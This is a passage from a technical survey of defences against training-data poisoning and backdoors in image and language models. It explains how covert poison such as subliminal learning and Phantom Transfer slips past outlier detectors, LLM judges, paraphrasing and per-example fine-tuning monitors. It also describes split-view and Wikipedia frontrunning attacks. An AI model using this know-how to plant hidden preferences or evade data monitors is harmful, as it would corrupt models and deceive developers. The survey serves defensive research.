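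Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the examples in each class instead of splitting them into groups. Let h be an example's representation, μ the average for its class, and v the direction in which the representations in that class vary most. The score is

((h − μ) · v)²

The developer removes the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrains the network from scratch.

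The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class. In the eight attacks they highlight, they added either 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. With 500, at most 7 poisoned images remained after cleaning. With 250, between 0 and 57 remained. Even in the run where 57 remained, retraining reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Removing most of the poisoned images was enough here because too few remained to install the backdoor.

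### Why rare poison disappears

The method relies on poison increasing the variance along its own direction. To see by how much, take the direction that separates poisoned from clean representations. Suppose that the clean examples have mean 0 and variance 1 along it, and that a share ε of the data is poison with the same variance but mean Δ. The overall mean is then εΔ. The clean centre lies εΔ from that mean and the poisoned centre lies (1 − ε)Δ from it. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the extra variance:

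(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

When the means of the poisoned and clean examples are six standard deviations apart (Δ = 6), 5% poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the original variance of 1, while 0.001% poison adds 0.00036.

Tran and colleagues also proved that their score separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if Δ² is at least 6/ε, provided that neither group has a variance above 1 in any direction. The last column of the table gives the smallest Δ that meets this condition. Smaller separations often work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

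| Poison share (ε) | Extra variance at Δ = 6 | Δ needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.24 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 1.71 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.036 | 77 |
| 0.001% | 0.00036 | 775 |

A share of 0.001% is 250 documents in 25 million. If the values along each direction follow a normal distribution, the random error in a variance measured on 25 million examples is about √(2/25,000,000), or 0.00028, which is nearly as much as the poison adds. The natural differences in variance between directions are far larger, so the direction of greatest variance will almost certainly be unrelated to the poison.

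The main difficulty in spotting the poisoned documents is finding the right direction among thousands. A developer who already knew it could discard everything more than five standard deviations out, which would catch about 210 of the 250 poisoned documents and only about 7 clean ones. The figure of 7 assumes a normal distribution. Real data has more extreme values, so the number of false alarms would be higher.

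### Correcting for natural variation

Larger amounts of poison can also stay hidden if the clean data varies more in some other direction. If the clean variance is 10 along one direction, then the poisoned direction, at 1 + 1.71 = 2.71, will not stand out. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in practice. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a single coloured pixel, and 125 poisoned images were enough for a 63% success rate. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when at least 512 images were poisoned but failed when between 64 and 256 were. In that range the method deleted clean images instead, and the backdoor was stronger than with no defence.

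SPECTRE first rescales the representations so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example above, whitening reduces the variance in one direction from 10 to 1 and leaves the variance in the poisoned direction at 2.71, which is now the largest.

To do this, the developer needs to know how the clean data varies, but has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Whitening with the mixture's variances would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering fails to reduce the share of poison, both without whitening and with this naive kind of whitening. SPECTRE instead uses robust estimators, which recover roughly the right mean and variances for normally distributed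 data even when a small share of it is arbitrary.

SPECTRE then gives each example a score that combines its overall distance from the centre with its distance along the top direction. In a test with 250 poisoned images and two trigger pixels, filtering by the combined score left 30 poisoned images in the data. Filtering by overall distance alone left 69, and filtering by the top direction alone left 97. Against the single-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every poison count that Hayase and colleagues tried.

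Robust estimation needs a great deal of data. There were only 5,000 clean images per class, each represented by 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE has to compress the representations first. Too much compression can lose the poisoned direction, and too little can make the estimates fail completely. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that SPECTRE became much less effective when the number of poisoned images rose from 500 to 5,000, probably because a robust estimator needs the clean data to be a clear majority.

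None of these methods works if the network represents poisoned examples much like clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral signatures on such examples. Of about 800 images in the affected class, 100 were poisoned. The researchers told the detector which class to examine and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half.

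### Backdoors and natural features

A better detector might find poisoned examples that these miss, but it would also have to assume something about the clean data or the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because many natural features, like a trigger, appear in a small share of the training examples and push the model strongly towards one class.

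The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Every poisoned picture was at least somewhat realistic and still had the right label. People who innocently photographed their cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset, and nobody could tell from the data alone which had happened.

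Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. From the pictures labelled "tennis ball" in unaltered ImageNet, a model learns to give that label to many other pictures when a ball is added to them. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most known types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

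Classical robust statistics avoids the problem by assuming that clean data follows a known form, such as a normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so detectors rely on other assumptions, which an attacker can try to violate. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Some other methods assume that the trigger is small or faint, but an attacker can use a larger, visible object such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which may be false when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

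The argument concerns what can be learned from the data alone, but a developer may also know who supplied each example and when. Whether someone planted the link between hats and cats also matters less if the developer wants to break it either way.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with some feature, when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

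s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must raise g from a low value when there is no poison to a high value when all the poison is present, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and the defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

Measuring strength directly would require knowing the feature in advance. The researchers instead trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used the results to estimate how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, and retrained. The table shows accuracy on test images containing the trigger for four of their eight attacks. Without an attack, this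 accuracy would be about 87%.

| Attack (share of all training images) | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | not reported | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

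The older methods did far worse here than in the papers that introduced them, which suggests that their success depends heavily on the attack. Only the new method worked well in all eight tests. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method that assumes poison does not help accuracy on clean data, slightly outperformed it in six, but reached only 71.3% in the last row of the table.

In another test, with 5% wrongly labelled poison, the new assumption failed at first. Half of the poison was enough to install the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves fixed this. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would not know this.

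Training 100,000 models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models. The cleaning also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the assumption, because strong features can be valuable. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each extra photograph quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. If a dataset contains no poison, the method could remove photographs like these first.

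## Filtering text with classifiers and language-model judges

A text filter searches for documents that fit a developer's description of unwanted material, whereas an outlier detector looks for unusual examples, whatever they are about. Large language models can apply almost any written description, but running one over a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much. Developers therefore filter in stages and run the expensive checks only on the few documents that need them.

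Keyword rules come first, because searching hundreds of millions of documents for a list of terms takes little compute. Documents that contain the terms go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document is unwanted. Documents that the classifier also flags can go to a language-model judge, which labels each one for keeping or removal according to written instructions.

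A pipeline like this removes a document only if every stage flags it. If three stages have a recall of 98%, 90% and 90%, and their misses are independent, the pipeline's recall is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 79%. False positive rates multiply too, which is the reason for having several stages. Rates of 8%, 10% and 10% combine to 0.08%. Later stages can correct the first stage's false positives but cannot recover documents it missed, so it makes sense to set the keyword rules to flag too much.

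Classifiers and language-model judges can remove text on a recognisable subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. Removing poisoned text is a different task, because an attacker can disguise it as ordinary text on any subject.

### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to train a language model that knows little about biological weapons. They measured its knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

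The keyword list had 6,178 terms, which a language model had picked out of scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant. The list flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the 410 million web documents. In a test, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage was a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents. Even when the researchers ran both stages on all the data, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

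The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter deleted every document that matched the keywords. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text, it deleted a matching document only if the classifier also flagged it.

| Accuracy | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
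|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on WMDP-Bio. The first row leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer options alone. In the second row, models couldn't compare the options to find the most likely one, and the filtered models did no better than chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiments, the research group EleutherAI wrote that the small effect on general tests had persuaded it that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

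Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers like those the test questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a forbidden topic comes up. That protection disappeared quickly, even when they fine-tuned only on Wikipedia text. They concede that 300 million tokens is not very many, but suspect that an attacker would struggle more to find suitable text than to pay for the computation.

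The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied to them. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool could look up much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied abstracts.

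A filter that removes a subject can work even if it misses some documents. A model probably needs many documents to learn virology, so it may learn little from the 2% that the keywords miss. A backdoor, however, may need only 250 documents, and an attacker can plant extra ones to make up for those that the filter catches.

The results may also not extend to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents. In their view, it does not work for propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without knowing particular facts. Most of the poisoning attacks described so far target propensities.

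### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A page about one subject can contain a few sentences about another. The early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English pages. A filter that works on whole documents can remove such phrases only by deleting the pages that contain them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read these tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

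Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown, which is the computation a filtered model needs to reach a given loss on medical text divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered whole documents and over 7,000 when they replaced tokens, and both figures grew with model size. Token filtering had the larger effect even though its classifier was less accurate at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.89 compared with 0.94 for the document classifier. It slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

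Filtering became much less effective when the researchers simulated labelling errors by flipping a small share of the classifier's labels at random. They found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes far more text than necessary and the model is large enough to learn other subjects from what is left.

The classifier has another weakness that matters for poisoning, which is that it recognises tokens about medicine, and these are not always the tokens from which a model learns medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that it could miss some highly influential tokens. The two sets of tokens seem to overlap enough for the filter to work on an ordinary subject, but an attacker can choose text that teaches a model something other than what the text appears to be about.

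### Subliminal learning

In an extreme case, the training text has no visible connection to what the model learns. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write strings of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, it came to favour owls too. A filter that searched the numbers for mentions of owls would find none.

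The effect was strongest when the teacher and student came from the same original model. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, it almost vanished. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student's parameters be w₀ and the teacher's w₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. On any given prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student trains to match them under a squared-error loss, its first step is

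η JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, small steps towards imitating the teacher never move the student away from the trait's direction and usually move it closer, even if the prompts are about something else. A student that started from a different model would have a different J, so the result could be positive or negative.

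This calculation doesn't cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, and a prompt can have a similar effect. Students trained on a steered teacher's text learned the teacher's vector, even when their answers didn't show the trait.

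In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made the transfer stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends more on accidental details of a model's parameters than on the meaning of the text. They also found that gradients from this text correlate with the teacher's steering vector, so auditors might one day detect the signal from gradients instead of by reading the text.

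The student also needs a lot of data, and most demonstrations used tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning the trait as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must infer a hidden vector from random samples of text that the vector influenced. Because subliminal learning requires both this much data and a shared original model, it would be hard to use against a company that keeps its models private.

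### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference between unrelated models. The training data paired ordinary instructions with very short answers, written by a teacher model that secretly favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject or that a judge rated as even slightly favourable to it. A typical remaining answer described an API, a link between computer programs, as "A software intermediary."

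They fine-tuned four students: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and the open-weight OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B. The attack success rate was how often a student named the target when asked, in 50 different ways, for its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The rate averaged 0.25% after training on clean data. After training on poisoned data written by Gemma-3, it averaged 51% across the four students and four targets. The attack also worked on three more models, though unevenly. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%.

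The researchers first checked their filters on a crude backdoor dataset, in which every poisoned example contained the made-up word "BadMagick". Both a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge caught 100% of these examples. On the covert datasets, every filter caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filter caught 4.1% to 5.4%, about the same as random deletion would, since the researchers had set it to flag 5% of clean data. A judge that was not told what to look for caught at most 1.2%. A judge that was told the attack method and target caught 1.4% to 5.8%. In the pro-British data, one answer it flagged was a party checklist that included "bin liners".

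Catching so few examples did little to stop the attack. The table gives success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini, the student model on which the researchers tested all 11 defences.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, compared with ordinary data | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
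| Judge, not told about the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, told the method and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest (another outlier detector) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

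Random deletion, included only for comparison, lowered the figure for the UK by 10 points, so small differences in the table probably mean little. Paraphrasing helped most overall, reducing the average success rate across all four students and targets to 36%, compared with 48% for the informed judge and 56% for random deletion. The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but it had learned from examples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have.

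The experiment may understate these defences in two ways. The informed judge was GPT-5.1-mini, which the researchers had already used to remove suspicious answers when they made the poison, so it was screening examples that it had already passed. A real attacker could arrange this only with access to the defender's judge. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE were also at a disadvantage, because Draganov and colleagues applied them to a separate, general-purpose model's representations of the text. Their inventors had applied them to the activations of the network trained on the poison.

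### How far the result extends

In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned. This could happen to a company that bought its whole dataset from one dishonest supplier, but not to a company with many suppliers. Diluting the poison weakened its effect, which here depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. With Gemma-3 as the student, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

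Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, perhaps because clean data rarely contains the trigger. A general preference has no trigger, so ordinary answers might pull the model back towards its usual preferences. If so, adding trusted data is a useful defence against this kind of attack.

The success rate also depended on the prompts. Five thousand poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, succeeded more than 50% of the time, while the same number of answers to more constrained questions succeeded less than 20% of the time. An open-ended request gives the teacher more freedom in its wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between writing styles and topics, which would explain how the preference passes from one model to another. They could not confirm this. When they tried to reproduce the effect with steering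 vectors, the resulting text openly praised the target but usually transferred the preference less well than the covert text did.

The attack doesn't work for every target. In a test with 30 famous people, the success rate on the largest Gemma-3 model rose by at least 10 percentage points for only 11 of them. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso.

All the answers in these datasets were short, and the attacks aimed only to change what a model favours. The researchers did not test whether the method could plant something more dangerous, such as a habit of writing insecure code. The samples looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

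The researchers also made a backdoored version of the attack, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. It survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, and was harder to detect after training. When the researchers directly asked models poisoned without a trigger about their preferences, a second model judged that something was wrong every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on the backdoored models.

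### Judging one example at a time

A judge that reads each example separately can miss a signal that many examples share. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 50% of clean answers and 52% of poisoned ones. Seeing it in one answer multiplies the odds that the answer is poisoned by 0.52/0.50, or only 1.04. But in 10,000 poisoned answers, the phrase would appear in about 5,200, compared with the 5,000 expected if the answers were clean. The standard deviation of the clean count is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50, so the excess is four standard deviations.

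A developer who counted the phrase across the whole dataset would therefore notice that it appeared too often, provided they had clean data for comparison and knew which phrase to count. If they instead counted 100,000 different features of the text, about three would show an excess that large by chance. Even if they found a real excess in a mixed dataset, they could only distrust the dataset as a whole. They couldn't tell which answers were poisoned, because most of the answers with the phrase would have contained it anyway.

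Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often screen the training examples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that attackers can evade monitors that check these examples one by one. The attackers encode information in harmless variations in the answers, so each example looks innocent and gives the monitor no basis for rejecting it.

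Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two of these attacks with harmless quiz questions, mixing 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. They gave a GPT-5 judge the codebook and a description of the attack, and it removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one. Judging examples one at a time can therefore work if the defender can tell the judge exactly what to look for. A real defender would rarely have the codebook, and Phantom Transfer doesn't use one.

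Partial knowledge of an attack can still help a great deal. Another test used planted data about Israeli dishes that looked harmless. Word counting caught none of it, while an informed judge caught all of it. Such a judge seems most useful once a developer has learned of a particular attack and wants to search old data for it.

### Rewriting the text

A developer who can't identify the poisoned documents could instead rewrite every document to try to destroy whatever the attacker put there. Some developers already have language models rephrase web pages to improve their quality, so for them this protection might take little extra work.

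Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on about 250 to 300 web documents for each of four kinds of poison. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked whether the poison was still there. The last column of the table shows the extra documents an attacker must plant, calculated with the earlier formula by treating rewriting as a filter.

| Poison | Share that survived rewriting | Extra documents needed |
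|---|---|---|
| A prompt repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% | 100 times as many |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% | 83 times as many |
| Trigger attached to a harmful exchange | 6.7% | 15 times as many |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% | 1.5 times as many |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings but, as expected, kept about two-thirds of the planted claims in the last row. A good paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, which is the harmful part of a planted claim. The harmful exchanges also survived in 70% of documents, though most lost their trigger. A model trained on the rewritten text might not learn the backdoor but could still learn from the harmful answers.

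The triggers in these tests were nonsense strings, which a rewriter is likely to remove. A trigger that is part of the text's meaning, such as a topic or a person's name, would probably survive more often. The tests also did not include training models on the rewritten documents, so the multipliers are only a rough guide to how much harder an attack becomes.

Phantom Transfer shows that rewriting can also fail when the poison is neither a strange string nor an explicit claim. This may be partly because the answers were so short. The paraphrasing model could do little more with "Charlotte Bronte" than turn it into "By Charlotte Bronte". Longer answers would give it more to change, but they would also give the teacher more text in which to hide a signal.

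Rewriting also means that another model writes the training data. If that model has a hidden preference, whether from its own training data or from tampering, subliminal learning suggests the preference could spread through the whole rewritten corpus. The risk would probably be greatest when the rewriter and the new model come from the same original model, as they might if a company used its earlier model to clean the data for its next one.

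## Judging data by its source and by a small trusted set

Outlier detectors, text filters and rewriting all work on the content of an example, which the attacker chooses. A developer usually also knows where and when they collected the example, and may have a small trusted set of data that someone has verified. Attackers have less control over these, though they can still exploit them.

### Links whose content changes

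Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only links and captions, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Users may download the images years later, by which time an attacker may have bought some of the domains that have expired and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the users see different content.

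The $60 estimate mentioned earlier comes from this work. For that much a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection.

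The attacker can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing images alone was enough. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, that had useful captions and were on domains costing at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way in 60% of attempts. A second attack, meant to get a chosen picture flagged as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

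The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign of such an attack in the two datasets they searched.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the maintainer publishes the hash of every image, a download program can hash each file it receives and discard any whose hash differs from the published one.

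Checking downloaded data against the maintainer's hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, provided that the maintainer calculated them before the attack. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most download scripts ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, and the researchers added a check to the most popular download tool.

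The check discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset of 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the available images, although no such attack was known to have happened. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design images to fool them.

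A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone hashed it, but not that the file was good in the first place. If an image was already poisoned, the hash ensures that every user gets the same poisoned image. Digital signatures have a similar limit, because they prove who vouched for a file but not whether that person was right. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, similarly concludes that hashes, signatures and records of a dataset's history improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a system will behave safely.

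Users also have to trust whoever publishes the hashes. A compromised maintainer could send different lists of hashes to different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log, like the existing one for website security certificates, so that users can confirm they all received the same list.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. A snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was taken, even if a volunteer removes it a minute later. An attacker who knows when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

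They could predict the copying time of most articles to within about 30 minutes. They estimated from records of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would stop anyone from editing that many articles, but an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would need only a tiny fraction of English Wikipedia's millions of articles.

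Wikipedia could copy its articles into the snapshot in a random order over 24 hours. A malicious edit on the English site stays up for 2.5 hours on average, so the snapshot would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of including it. The attacker would need roughly ten times as many edits, assuming they don't repeat the edit from other accounts whenever someone reverts it.

A more thorough defence is to copy the articles, wait a day, and then apply any reversions trusted moderators made in the meantime. About half of reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would reduce the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%.

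Both defences depend on someone noticing the edit. Fewer people watch obscure articles and articles in smaller languages, and an edit that looks reasonable may stay up indefinitely. Most of the web has no moderators, so waiting would do little for Common Crawl.

### Limiting an attack by its dates

Developers can also use dates to protect against attacks with very many poisoned examples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by how long ago the poisoning began (earliness) and how long it lasted (duration). The proposed defence, temporal aggregation, trains a series of models, each on data from n consecutive periods, and takes a majority vote among the k most recent models.

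Suppose a company trains a new spam filter every month on the last three months of email (n = 3) and lets the latest 24 filters vote (k = 24). An attack that began within the last four months can affect only the four newest filters. An earlier four-month attack can affect six, because the filters trained in the two months after it still use some of the poisoned email.

If 20 filters call a message spam and 4 don't, switching six votes still leaves a majority of 14 to 10. No four-month attack can change this answer, even if the attacker wrote every email in those months. This guarantee is called a certificate, a proof that no poisoning within a stated budget can change a given output. The company can also calculate from the votes that forcing even a tie would require switching eight of them, which would take an attack of at least six months.

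The proof holds only if the dates are right. Anyone can put a false date on a web page, so developers should use their own record of when a document arrived, or the date an archive first saved it. A patient attacker can also outlast the limit, and filters up to two years old will be slow to recognise new kinds of spam. Training two dozen versions of a large language model would cost far too much.

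An option that takes less work is to use older data for topics where a campaign is under way. For example, a crawl from before the surge in pages from the Pravda network's English site would contain very little of the site's material.

Dates may also help against an attacker who has access to a model while the company is training it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that such an attacker might use the model to create innocent-looking data, perhaps with an improved form of subliminal learning. If so, the company could treat data generated midway through training as a special case, because text that existed before training began cannot have been tailored to the model in this way.

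### When most of the data is bad

Most defences assume that only a minority of the data is poisoned. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), asked what can be learned when most of the data is poisoned. In their setting, a fraction α of the data is real and the rest can be anything. If α is one quarter, an attacker can fill the other three quarters with three fake datasets, each as plausible as the real one, and no algorithm could tell which of the four is genuine.

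An algorithm can still return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. In what the researchers call the semi-verified model, the developer also has a few verified points and can use them to pick the right candidate from the list.

For example, suppose that 1,000 measurements form four groups of 250, centred on 10, 30, 50 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 5. Three verified measurements of 27, 34 and 31 clearly match the group at 30. The average of those three has a standard error of 5/√3, or about 2.9, while the average of the group's 250 measurements has a standard error of 5/√250, or about 0.3. Choosing between four candidates takes far fewer verified points than estimating the answer from verified data alone. The difference is greatest when the answer is a long list of numbers instead of just one.

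A cleverer attacker would put some of the fake points beside the real group, which shifts its centre without creating a new candidate. Someone using the verified points to pick a group can then choose the correct one and still get a poor estimate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the answers chosen from them had large errors.

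Backdoors are a harder problem for this approach. Verified data is useful for choosing between two models only if the models behave differently on it, and a backdoored model may match a clean one on every example without the trigger.

### Finding data to trust

Many defences start from a trusted set of 100 to 1,000 examples, and they can fail badly if that set contains any poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of five such defences, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One did worse than its random baseline when a single image in a set of 100 was poisoned. Developers can't rely on people to keep poison out either, since 48 professional annotators in the same tests missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had slightly altered features and correct labels.

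These tests come from *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which introduced Meta-Sift, a method for choosing a trusted set automatically. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples. Since nobody knows at the start which examples are clean, Meta-Sift looks for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It needs only two training passes through the data, and the sifting takes minutes.

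Meta-Sift can identify about 5% of a dataset as clean with high confidence, or 2,500 images in CIFAR-10. This is much easier than removing all the poison, because the method can reject nearly every clean image as long as it accepts no poisoned ones. Existing defences worked at least as well with the sifted images as with randomly chosen clean images.

An adaptive attacker would try to make poison that a clean model already fits well, much as Koh and colleagues did against the loss detector. Correctly labelled poison may come close to this without special effort. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 images ranked least likely to be clean from a set of 50,000. On average, this caught at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. The test is a somewhat unfair measure of Meta-Sift, which was designed to find clean images, and the top of its ranking could still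 be clean.

### Learning from known poison

Someone who checks examples to confirm that some are clean may also find poisoned ones, which most defences don't use. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, compares every training image with verified clean and poisoned examples. For CIFAR-10, they used two clean images from each of the ten classes and just two poisoned images.

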